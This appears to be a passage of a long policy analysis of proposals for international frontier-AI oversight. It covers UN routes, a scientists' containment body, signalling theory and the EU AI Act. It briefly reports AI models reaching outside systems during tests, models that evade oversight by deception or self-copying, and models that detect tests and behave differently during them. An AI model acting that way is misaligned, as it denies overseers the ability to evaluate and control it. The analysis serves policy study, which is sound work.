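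An Assembly resolution cannot compel a country to admit inspectors or regulate a company. That would take a treaty, which binds only the states that ratify it, and the countries that matter most may refuse to join. For example, a majority in the Assembly opened negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and 122 countries adopted the text in 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. Norway, now one of the leaders of the AI coalition, did not take part in those talks.

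Only the Security Council can impose duties on all countries without their consent. A binding measure needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. The Council used this power in 2004, when it ordered all countries to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. The permanent members supported the order because it served their security and did not restrict their weapons.

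Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons might pass for the same reasons. But the 2004 order and the treaty banning biological weapons already prohibit developing them, with or without AI. A new ban would add something only if it also imposed requirements on developers, such as testing their models for this danger and reporting the results. The United States would be much more likely to resist those requirements.

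### Starting outside the UN

A smaller group of governments could avoid most of these obstacles by starting work on its own. It could agree on standards without Russia's consent and choose members that know how to test models. The United States might also find such a group easier to join. In February the American representative said her government would support "like-minded nations working together" on AI, although she was talking about developing the technology rather than overseeing it.

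Countries outside the group would lose their say. Mills cited a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly poorer ones, took no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives. In the February debate, Uruguay, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries and China, asked for frameworks that guaranteed those countries fair inclusion. If they have no seat, nobody has to consider whether a new safety rule will delay their access to a model or whether the tests it requires cover their languages.

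Leaving them out would also make oversight less effective. An AI agent can attack a computer in any country, and a government that did not help write the reporting rules has less reason to follow them. Fu warned the Council that rival technology blocs could produce incompatible standards and endanger security. The practical point is sound, even though China has an interest in making it.

However, a seat at the UN does not provide the experts, computers or model access that a country needs to evaluate frontier AI. A smaller body that paid for these could do more for Kenya than an Assembly committee with no budget. The smaller body's members would have to promise the money at the start, because they would have less reason to offer it once the standards were in place.

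An oversight body can also start outside the UN and join it later. Governments signed the treaty that established the aviation organisation in 1944, before the UN existed, and the organisation became a UN agency three years later. The Soviet Union did not attend the founding conference but joined the organisation in 1970. An AI body could follow the same path if its founders opened it to any country that accepted the rules and reported to the Global Dialogue from the beginning. This looks more promising than waiting for a UN treaty, provided that poorer countries help write the first standards.

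### The scientists' containment body

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, proposed a body with a much narrower job than the one in the September call. It would set standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks, and it would keep a registry of significant security incidents, which would eventually become public. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), the scientists considered voluntary commitments insufficient and wanted companies to adopt strict containment immediately, while governments worked on formal oversight.

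Their main safeguard is an air gap, a physical separation between the test computers and outside networks. In the summer's incidents, a real air gap would have kept both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models away from outside systems.

The air gap has drawbacks, however. Evaluators need to know how an agent behaves on the open internet, and a simulated internet may not reproduce that behavior. The scientists asked for the air gap only "initially", so someone would have to decide when a model was safe enough to connect. An air gap during testing also provides no protection after a model is released.

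iXBT's *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* reported two objections. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the European Commission's technology policy, said the AI Act already offered enough protection. That may be true within the EU's market, but the Act cannot govern how an American company tests a model that it does not offer in Europe. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist who did not sign, called the incidents engineering failures rather than evidence of an existential threat. He could be right and the proposal would still make sense, since engineering failures are what containment standards are meant to prevent.

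The proposal's narrow scope makes it easier to start than a general AI institution. An inspector can check whether a testing company has an air gap without judging how intelligent the model is. The registry would need more cooperation, because companies would have to disclose incidents that might embarrass them and some governments would want to keep details of their own systems secret.

### Canada's technology stability board

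Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has promoted a different body, which he calls a "technology stability board". He was discussing it well before the scientists published their letter. According to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, he said on 22 September that he had spoken to his G7 counterparts about it that day, and that it would evaluate models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they were supposed to do.

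Carney had suggested the previous week that an AI board could resemble the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board came out of the financial reforms that Burnham also takes as his model. The United States and China are both members, so it would be a natural model for a body that Canada hoped both would join.

Solomon's description does not quite match that model, because the financial board leaves inspecting banks to national regulators. A board that tested models itself would need technical staff, secure computers and agreements with the developers. A board that only coordinated national AI institutes could start sooner, but Canada would depend on the American institute for findings about most frontier models.

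The financial board also has only 24 member countries, along with EU institutions and other international bodies, and consults about 70 other jurisdictions through regional groups. A board built the same way would consult most poorer countries but not give them a vote. That might be acceptable if the board only gave technical advice, but less so if its judgment determined which models those countries could use.

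Canada has not made clear how far it will lead. When reporters asked Solomon about this on 23 September, he pointed to domestic legislation and a $150 million investment in Bengio's work on safer AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

By 3 December he was more insistent, saying that countries needed to set up the board "very quickly". This was days after an apparent attack on Canadian government systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. He did not say whether countries had agreed to create the board, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). The $2 million he announced that day for cybersecurity research went to Canada's own AI Safety Institute.

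## Is a leader's statement a stronger signal than an agency's position?

A leader's statement is usually the better guide to what a government might decide to do about frontier AI, because a leader, unlike an agency, can direct ministries. An agency's position is the better guide to what the government knows about the models and whether it has anyone able to check them. The credibility of either depends mostly on how much money and effort it requires. A government with no plan to regulate AI could have signed the September call almost as easily as a committed one, but few governments would pay a team of engineers for five years only to appear sincere.

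### Why a signal has to cost something

Governments often have reasons to exaggerate their intentions. A leader may want to look responsible at home or get invited to the next meeting. Other governments know this, but sincere and insincere governments can use the same words, so no one can tell them apart by their words alone. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper by the political scientist Kai Quek, starts from this problem. In the worst case, it leads to war because neither side can convince the other how far it would go.

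Signing even a dramatic text can require little commitment, so a signature may be a poor guide to the signer's plans. In March 2023, Elon Musk was the best-known signatory of a letter asking companies to pause work on more powerful AI for six months. CBS News reported that he was quietly founding his own AI company at the time.

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), James Fearon models a crisis in which two governments compete for the same thing and each can escalate, back down or attack. In the model, a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down incurs an audience cost, the political damage from going back on a public commitment. This damage grows as the crisis escalates.

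*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) summarises the argument that a public threat then helps the leader in two ways. The opponent can infer that the leader is serious, because a bluffer would be less willing to take the risk. The threat may also make backing down worse for the leader than fighting. Fearon expected democracies to benefit most because their voters can remove a leader.

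Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) compares two ways leaders can make their signals credible. A leader who "ties hands" suffers a penalty only after breaking a commitment. A leader who "sinks costs" spends money at the start, for example by building up an army, and cannot recover it whatever happens. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely because both sides can make it too hard to back down. For AI, a prime minister could tie hands by promising mandatory testing by a certain date, or sink costs by building a laboratory to do the tests.

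Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) explains why a sincere leader may still fail to keep an international agreement. While leaders bargain with foreign governments, they also bargain with parliaments, parties and interest groups at home. Putnam calls the set of agreements that could win enough domestic support a "win-set". A leader who signs an agreement outside the win-set may be forced to break it, which Putnam calls "involuntary defection". A signature is therefore better evidence of what the leader wants than of what the country will do.

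Putnam also gives a reason to take joint statements seriously. At a 1978 economic summit in Bonn, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise to world levels. Both governments largely kept their word, although the leaders had not signed a treaty. In each country, some officials already wanted the policy but had been losing the argument at home, and the international deal gave them enough support to win. An official who wants mandatory AI tests could similarly use a prime minister's signature on the September call against a reluctant finance ministry.

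### Four kinds of cost in AI policy

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied signalling theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They describe four kinds of cost, two from Fearon and two from Quek's paper. Quek's are instalment costs, which a government incurs over several years, and reducible costs, which it incurs at the start but can partly recover later, depending on what it does. The first three columns of the table summarise their scheme, and the last applies it to the debate over frontier AI.

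| Kind of cost | When the government pays | CSET's examples | Example in frontier AI oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public promises to test models | Albanese's promise of a regulator for frontier AI companies |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Licensing and registration rules, testing facilities | A secure laboratory for testing models |
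| Instalment costs | Over several years | Continuing verification, tracking how data centres use AI chips | Salaries and computing power for an AI institute |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with some recovery later | Models that people can interpret more easily, work on investment standards | Shared evaluation tools that later save each country from doing its own tests |

A joint statement falls in the first row. But a policy statement binds a leader only if someone would punish the leader for breaking it, and for most statements about AI, nobody has shown that anyone would. The other three rows are easier to check, because an observer can look up whether a parliament approved the money and whether the institute hired the staff.

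CSET's report also warns that people can misread signals. For example, American officials have often promoted "democratic AI", which shows a commitment to human rights but can offend partners that do not share those values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. Companies make a government's signals even harder to read, because they lead much of the innovation and may want something different from their government. If a president promises strict testing while the country's largest developer lobbies against it, foreign governments have to guess which will win.

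According to CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023), Daniels applied the idea to Biden's executive order on AI in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and emphasised the need for clear signals. The order was good evidence of what Biden's government intended, but not of what the United States would do after he left office, since Trump revoked it.

### Do leaders pay for breaking their word?

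*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence that leaders lose public support at home when they make a threat and don't carry it out. Tomz asked more than a thousand American adults to read about a country that sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one version, the American president stayed out. In another, the president threatened to push the invaders back by force, but did nothing when they kept going.

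The United States failed to stop the invasion in both versions, but disapproval of how the president had handled the situation was 33 per cent among those who read that he had stayed out and 49 per cent among those who read that he had made an empty threat. The difference of 16 percentage points is Tomz's estimate of the audience cost. It was larger when the president had done more than make a verbal threat before backing down, and politically active people reacted especially strongly.

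Some of those 16 points may reflect disapproval of the threat itself. *Two Types of Audience Costs?*, a short research summary on a political science teaching site, describes the theory that people punish leaders for threatening force as well as for inconsistency, and an experiment to separate the two reactions. A president who stays out has neither threatened force nor been inconsistent, so Tomz's comparison combines the two penalties. A call for AI oversight doesn't threaten force, so a leader who abandoned one would face only the penalty for inconsistency.

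Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, also objected that Tomz had shown that audience costs exist but had not compared them with the political damage from going to war. A leader who would lose 16 points of approval by backing down and 30 by fighting should still back down. Trager and Vavreck therefore measured a president's approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war. The same comparison matters for AI. A prime minister who drops a promise of mandatory testing may face some embarrassment, but keeping it could delay the country's access to new models and annoy the US government.

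Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. They gave four reasons:

- Leaders avoid clear threats because they want to keep their options open.
- The public cares more about the results of a policy than about whether the leader was consistent.
- People worry about their country's honour whether or not the leader has made a threat.
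- Authoritarian governments do not understand democratic threats in the way the theory assumes.

They found no case in which a public that opposed a hard line punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. They also drew on a 1977 study by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who searched twentieth-century crises for threats that created a new commitment for the leader who made them. Snyder and Diesing found none, but they did find many warnings of unspecified "grave consequences".

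These results don't refute the experiments, because if leaders expect the public to punish an empty threat, they will avoid making one, and historians will find few leaders who were punished. Snyder and Borghard acknowledge this difficulty. But the historical and experimental evidence both suggest that a leader who avoids a clear commitment has little to fear from the public.

### From military threats to a call for oversight

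The September call is far vaguer than the threat in Tomz's experiment. The hypothetical president in that experiment said what he would do and what would prompt it, and everyone could see that he had not followed through. The September call sets no deadline, so nobody could show that its signatories had failed to follow through.

The vagueness was partly deliberate. Stubb told Politico he was worried about biological weapons made with AI, attacks by AI agents and the lethal use of autonomous systems, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). The joint text names neither biological nor autonomous weapons. The interview is therefore a better guide to what Finland's president thinks than the document he recruited others to sign.

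Snyder and Borghard list the excuses leaders have used to escape a vague threat, and several would work for the September call. A government could argue a dangerous model was not a "frontier" model, much as a leader in a missile crisis could say the missiles were not offensive. It could claim to have kept its word by merely attending a meeting where officials "explored" an institution. Or it could say the real action would come later, perhaps at the G20.

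Evidence from trade policy may be a closer guide, because trade agreements, like AI rules, are about regulation rather than war. In a survey experiment, Chaudoin (2012) told some people that their leader had broken a trade agreement. People with no opinion about trade reacted to the broken promise, but those who already supported or opposed free trade barely changed their view of the leader.

On AI, that group could be large, since many voters probably have no view on mandatory pre-deployment testing. But the same people are unlikely to notice if a government stops working on it. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs require a free press, because the public otherwise has no reliable way to learn whether a policy has failed. This matters for the September call because its signatories include Kazakhstan,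 Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The ruler or other members of the elite might still punish an official there for backing down, but outsiders would find that hard to observe.

A promise to regulate AI is more informative than a military threat if the government keeps it. A successful threat requires almost no spending, because the opponent gives way and the army stays at home, but a government that promises an AI regulator has to pay for it even if every company cooperates. Observers can therefore learn a great deal from the first budget after the promise.

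A serious AI accident could also cause political trouble for a leader who had signed the September call. Opposition parties would quote it and ask what the government had done since. But Snyder and Borghard's evidence suggests that voters would blame the leader mainly for the harm, and would be nearly as angry with a leader who had never signed. If so, the fear of an accident gives leaders a reason to regulate AI, but having signed the call adds little to that reason.

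Other governments probably pay closer attention than voters do. Støre and Stubb persuaded their colleagues to join, and would lose credibility with them if they dropped the subject. A leader who endorsed the text a month later has much less to lose. The initiators' signatures are therefore stronger evidence of their intentions than the later ones are, even though everyone signed the same text.

A statement can also be informative when the leader risks nothing at home by making it. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) showed that even "cheap talk", meaning statements that carry no direct penalty for the speaker, can change what governments believe about each other's intentions. He argues that a government that starts to see another as hostile may look for new allies or build up its forces. A leader who makes a hostile demand risks this reaction, so the demand suggests that the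 leader cares about the subject.

Signing a text that Trump opposed carried a similar but milder risk. Canada and Australia depend on the United States for their security, so their signatures are probably a stronger signal than that of a country with little to lose by displeasing it. However, the leaders had worded the text so gently that they could reasonably expect no punishment.

### An example with invented numbers

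Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a signature should change an observer's mind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 per cent of governments will require independent tests of frontier models and enforce the requirement within three years. Of those governments, 90 per cent sign a joint statement beforehand, but so do 60 per cent of the rest.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 governments, 300 will act, and 270 of them sign. Of the 700 that will not act, 420 also sign. This means 270 of the 690 signatories, or 39 per cent, will act. Learning that a government has signed therefore raises the chance that it will act from 30 to 39 per cent.

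Now suppose the observer learns instead that a government has passed a binding law on testing. Half of the governments that will act have passed one, as have 5 per cent of those that will not act, which never enforce it. That gives 150 governments that will act and 35 that will not, so the chance that this government will act rises to 81 per cent.

| What the observer learns | Governments that will act (of 300) | Governments that will not (of 700) | Chance that the government will act |
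|---|---|---|---|
| It signed the statement | 270 | 420 | 39% |
| It did not sign | 30 | 280 | 10% |
| It passed a binding law | 150 | 35 | 81% |
| It passed no law | 150 | 665 | 18% |

Passing a law is more informative than signing, even though fewer serious governments do it. A serious government is only one and a half times as likely to sign as one that will not act (90 against 60 per cent), but ten times as likely to pass a law (50 against 5 per cent). Any signal, including one from an agency, is less informative the more often governments send it without meaning it.

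With these numbers, a refusal to sign changes the estimate more than a signature does. It lowers the chance from 30 to 10 per cent, because nearly every serious government signs. Real refusals are harder to interpret. An observer using these numbers on 21 September would have concluded that France was unlikely to act, yet France endorsed the September call within five weeks.

Once a government has passed the law, its signature adds little evidence that it will act. If the two signals are independent, a government that has done both has an 87 per cent chance of acting, compared with 81 per cent for the law alone. They are probably not independent, since the same prime minister may be behind both, and the signature would then add even less.

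### Whose word can bind a state?

A costly signal is evidence of what a government will do, while a legal commitment creates a duty that other governments can invoke. Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the main rule on who can commit a state to a treaty, allows heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers to conclude one without showing written authorisation, known as full powers. Anyone else normally needs full powers, unless the states' past practice or the circumstances show that they meant to do without them.

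A foreign minister has the same standing as a president because other governments must be able to rely on the person who conducts a country's foreign relations, without investigating cabinet politics before each conversation. In an early case, Norway's foreign minister, Nils Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat in 1919 that Norway would make no difficulties about Denmark's claim to the whole of Greenland. Norway later occupied part of the island's east coast, and in 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that Ihlen's spoken reply had bound his country.

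The three foreign ministers who signed the September call had the same legal capacity as the presidents and prime ministers, so Türkiye's signature, which came from a minister, ranks no lower in law than South Africa's. A minister's signature may be weaker evidence of political priority, though, because a president's time is scarcer.

A state can also bind itself through a unilateral declaration, without a treaty. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in its Guiding Principles on such declarations (2006). The speaker must have the authority to bind the state, which presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers have because of their office. The declaration must be public and show an intention to be bound. Its terms must be clear and specific, and any doubt counts against finding an obligation.

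The principles rest largely on the Nuclear Tests cases. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. The following year the French president, foreign minister and defence minister said publicly that France would end those tests after its 1974 series. In December 1974 the Court ruled by nine votes to six that these statements had legally bound France, without any need for negotiation or formal acceptance. Since France had a duty to stop, the Court saw nothing left to decide.

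A president's statement does not always create a legal duty. In a 1975 interview, Mali's president suggested that his country would accept the findings of an African mediation commission in its border dispute with Burkina Faso. The International Court of Justice found in 1986 that he had not intended to create a legal duty.

The September call fails the same tests. The leaders had the authority to bind their states but did not express an intention to do so. France promised to end a specific activity of its own, whereas the signatories mainly asked others to act. Even their request to UN members, which include all of their own countries, was to "explore" an institution.

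The Paris Call of November comes a little closer to binding its signatories. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada uses "we commit" where the September call uses "call for", which makes it easier to accuse a signatory of breaking its word. But companies and civil society groups signed the same text, which would be odd if states meant it to create legal duties, and it leaves most of the details for later.

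An AI institute normally has no power to bind its country. Its director is not one of the three officials named in Article 7, so his or her unauthorised signature on a treaty would have no legal effect unless the government later confirmed it. The government could give the director written authority to sign a particular agreement. Under the 2006 principles, other officials may also bind the state within their own field if it has authorised them. In most cases, an institute signs only a memorandum.

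### The case for agency positions

An institute can be far more specific than a leader. Its staff can work out, for example, how much access to a model counts as "sufficient", a word the September call does not define.

Leaders themselves rely on this expertise, and the signatories of the Paris Call looked to the network of AI institutes for help with the technical work. Wong gave an example of such work at the October meeting. Singapore hosts an exchange of researchers, developers and governments that has agreed on a list of priorities for AI safety research, according to CNA.

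Unlike a leader's statement, an agency's position is also backed by spending on staff and operations. When Canada created its AI Safety Institute in 2024, the government set aside C$50 million over five years. This funding is an instalment cost, and it also has practical value because trained evaluators remain available whatever the prime minister says next. A government can cut the budget, but it has to do so openly and dismiss staff.

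Institutes have outlasted the leaders who created them. Britain's opened under Sunak and has continued under Starmer and Burnham. In America, Trump revoked Biden's executive order but kept the institute that Biden's government had set up, along with its staff's knowledge. His administration renamed the institute and shifted its priorities towards national security and the competitiveness of American companies.

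That history also shows the weakness of an agency's position as a signal. A minister can ignore an institute's warning that a model is dangerous, and unless a law gives the institute the right to test models, it sees only what companies allow. Foreign governments should therefore treat the institute's findings as good evidence about the models, but not assume that the president or prime minister agrees with the policy those findings seem to support.

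### The case for leaders

Leaders can settle disputes that an agency cannot. If a government wants to make companies test their models, the technology ministry may fear losing investment, the trade ministry may worry about American retaliation, and the finance ministry has to pay for the regulator. An agency's director has no authority over these ministries. A prime minister who has publicly taken a position can order them to agree, or at least make it awkward for them to keep refusing.

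Leaders can also contact one another directly and agree quickly. When Støre messaged Carney about the September call, Carney replied, "Of course. We're in", according to reporter.gr. Two AI institutes might have needed months of consultation with their ministries to issue a joint text of any political importance. The drawback is that a leader who agrees within ten minutes has not yet asked the ministries whether they can deliver.

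Public attention is the third advantage. Few people read an institute's technical report, but newspapers on several continents covered the September call. Wong explained his signature to Singaporeans on Facebook the next day. If audience costs for AI promises exist, they are more likely to affect a leader who has defended the promise at home than one whose office only added a name to a list.

A leader's statement with no money or law behind it is probably a weaker signal of what a government will do than an agency with several years of funding and a legal right to test. It is a stronger signal than an agency's unfunded memorandum, because the leader could still provide the money or law. The strongest signal would combine the two, such as a speech in which a prime minister announces a duty on companies, names the institute that will enforce it, and commits a budget.

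### Former leaders

Former presidents and prime ministers lend AI appeals their fame and experience, but they no longer control a ministry or a budget. *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a September 2025 appeal, lists 11 former heads of state and ministers among more than 300 prominent supporters. They include former presidents Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, Mary Robinson of Ireland and Francisco Sagasti of Peru, and former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta.

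Their demand was stronger than anything in the September call, and it is level 5 on the support scale. They urged governments to agree on international limits for AI ("red lines") by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The appeal's website gives examples, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but the campaign does not endorse any particular limit. By early December 2026, governments had not begun to negotiate such an agreement.

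Press coverage can blur the difference between past and present leaders. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) referred to "more than 200 world leaders, Nobel laureates, and other industry experts". It named only one national leader, Robinson, who left office in 1997. Two non-profit groups and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, organised the letter, according to a press release from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, and no government had to approve the text.

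The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, published a declaration on 27 March 2026. Five former presidents and prime ministers signed it: Santos, Robinson, Gro Harlem Brundtland of Norway, Helen Clark of New Zealand and Elbegdorj Tsakhia of Mongolia. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) rejects the arguments that technology moves too fast to regulate and that companies will regulate themselves. It asks mainly for a more inclusive global dialogue with an "essential role" for the UN. It belongs at level 1 because it names the risks and defends regulation in general but does not propose a specific form of oversight.

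Santos and Robinson signed both documents, so the difference of four levels does not mean they changed their minds in six months. Each text reflects what its organisers wanted to say. The two former leaders risked little by signing either, since they would not have to fund a regulator, answer to a parliament or negotiate with Trump the following week. In the invented example, a former leader's signature should leave the estimate of what the country's government will do at almost exactly 30 per cent.

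Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, signed the Elders' declaration alongside the former leaders and was the one signatory still in government. President Ruto endorsed the September call six months later. The declaration does not indicate whether Thigo signed on behalf of his government, but an observer of Kenyan policy still had more reason to notice his name than Robinson's, because he could take the subject to his president.

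Former leaders may have more influence in private than through what they sign, because a sitting prime minister is more likely to respond to a former boss than to a petition. Støre worked for Brundtland when she was prime minister and was later her chief of staff at the World Health Organization, though neither has said that she had any part in the September call.

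## Do governments act on what their leaders sign?

Governments have mostly kept their promises to pay for research and testing on frontier AI, but have rarely kept promises to restrict what companies do. The EU is the main exception, but it adopted its AI Act in 2024, before Ursula von der Leyen signed the September call.

### The thresholds promised in Seoul

In May 2024, 27 countries and the EU promised to develop shared thresholds for severe risks from frontier AI. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they said a model could pose such risks if it could meaningfully help people acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself.

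Naming the abilities was easier than setting thresholds for them, which also requires governments to choose a test and decide which result counts as severe. One government might want to act once a model can help a trained biologist, while another might wait until it can guide a beginner through every step.

Governments had wanted proposals in time for the Paris summit, but the summit's statement contained no thresholds, and neither the September call nor the Paris Call set any. Nine of the 20 countries that backed the September call at its launch, along with the EU, had made the Seoul promise 28 months earlier. They were now asking states to meet when models crossed thresholds, but they had still not agreed on what those thresholds should be.

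The companies did more. Sixteen had promised in Seoul to publish their own thresholds, and four others joined them later. In its 2025 survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published safety policies. But each company chose its own thresholds and can change them, so these policies are no substitute for a common threshold.

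Governments did keep their Seoul promise to support further scientific reports on AI risk. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition of the International AI Safety Report (2026), advised by a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. This promise was easier to keep because it didn't require any company to change its behaviour.

The experts also said that some models can now detect tests and behave differently during them, so a model could stay below a threshold in testing but exceed it in use.

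### Britain's missing bill

Labour weakened its manifesto promise of binding frontier AI regulation within weeks of the 2024 election. In that July's King's Speech, which set out the government's planned laws, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* reported that people expected a draft bill by the end of 2024 and later a consultation, but neither had appeared 20 months after the speech. The 2026 King's Speech did not mention an AI bill either, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*.

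Andy Burnham's government has not revived the manifesto promise to regulate the companies. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. The next day, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support a Labour MP's bill to prohibit superintelligent AI but were "exploring" narrower measures on national security. Opposing that bill did not break the promise, but the government offered no bill of its own.

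In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, replied that his announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She added that incident reporting, the most modest measure under consideration, might apply only to essential-service operators that suffer an attack.

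The law that Burnham promised to pass on 30 November has the same limitation. According to 10 Downing Street, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will toughen security rules for services such as health, energy and water, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital might have to report it, but the bill, as Burnham's office described it, does not require the agent's developer to do so.

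Britain has not fulfilled its promise of an AI law, but Prime Minister Burnham has been quicker to spend money. The Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. His office did not say how much of it would go to testing. Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

### What compliance scores measure

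The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has for decades scored how well G7 members keep their summit promises, including some on AI. It selects some commitments from each summit and looks for public evidence of what the seven countries and the EU did about them before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act or doing the opposite. The group then converts the average score to a percentage on a linear scale, where −1 becomes 0%, 0 becomes 50%, and +1 becomes 100%.

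Suppose four members comply fully with a promise to support AI testing, three comply partly and one does nothing. The average score is (4 − 1) ÷ 8, or 0.375, which converts to about 69 per cent. This does not mean that the members have done 69 per cent of what they promised, because the result would be 50 per cent even if all eight had only started work.

The scores are useful for comparing members on the same promise, but much less useful for comparing different promises. A government could comply fully with a promise to "promote" safe AI by funding a research programme, but it would need to pass a law to keep a promise to require testing. Leaders could therefore improve their scores by promising less. Legislation also often takes longer than the year or so between summits, so a government drafting a serious law might score no better than one that had held a few meetings.

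The method would have another weakness if applied to the September call. Governments can "explore" an institution with little effort, so a high score would show that they had done what they said, but not that anyone had checked a model.

### What the signatories have at home

A more informative measure is whether a signatory has a law that binds developers and a body that can test their models. The table covers six of the original signatories.

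| Signatory | Binding law on frontier AI | Public body | Known budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, with enforcement powers over developers since 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Canada | None in force; an earlier AI bill lapsed in January 2025 | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years |
| Australia | Announced in November 2026, initially without a draft bill | Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million to establish it |
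| Singapore | None; voluntary guidelines | Singapore AI Safety Institute | S$50 million for the research centre that became the institute |
| Norway | A law to apply the EU's AI Act, drafted in 2025 | AI Norway, mainly an advisory body | Not known |
| Kenya | None in force; a national strategy | A government office in the international network of AI institutes | Not known |

A signature is a poor guide to a government's ability to test models. Most of these signatories have a body with some expertise, but only the EU, whose law also applies in Finland, Germany and the other member states, can already compel a frontier developer to cooperate. Britain did not sign the September call at its launch, although its institute has far more money than Singapore's or Canada's.

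The EU's rules come close to what the September call asked of companies. Developers of models that could cause widespread harm must test them, deliberately look for weaknesses, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Developers who let anyone download their models are not exempt. These duties began in August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information and carry out its own evaluations of models.

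The Commission started by requesting information from companies in late August, before the September call, and by October it was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about safety and security, Arab48 reported. Probably only some of those answers concerned safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that about ten companies received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. The Commission also told companies how an outside evaluation should work. A request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law, so it is too early to know how strictly the Commission will use its powers.

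The EU delayed another part of the same law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. Virkkunen said companies first needed technical standards and guidelines, and denied that the EU was "backing down", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The final change took effect in July 2026 and moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

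The duties covering uses such as recruitment were due to begin on 2 August 2026, the same day as the new powers over general-purpose models, but the EU postponed them to December 2027. It also postponed the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The EU thus gave most businesses that build or use high-risk systems more time while increasing the pressure on frontier developers. This is consistent with the September call, which concerns only frontier models. But if even a legal duty can be postponed when companies and governments say they are not ready, an unwritten promise is less secure.

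### Do von der Leyen and Virkkunen disagree?

On 9 October, less than three weeks after von der Leyen endorsed exploring an international institution, Virkkunen said the AI Act was enough to address the risks from rogue AI systems.

The two positions are compatible because Virkkunen was describing what the EU can do under its own law, whereas the September call is addressed to all UN members, most of which have no comparable law. In August she had called losing human control of AI one of the most serious security risks and repeated that governments needed to cooperate, according to *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (Cakirtekin, 2026).

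Virkkunen said that companies and governments abroad pay attention to EU rules, which helps Europe set standards for others. She also predicted that countries unwilling to regulate AI would soon change their minds because of the risk of serious incidents, TVN24 reported. If other countries copied the EU's rules, there would be less need for an international institution to write new ones.

An official who thinks the existing law is enough also has less reason to spend staff time negotiating an institution. Von der Leyen leads the Commission, so she can settle the matter there. Until she assigns people or money to the international work, Virkkunen's statement is probably the better guide to what the Commission will do first.

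### The president's words and the testing centre in Washington

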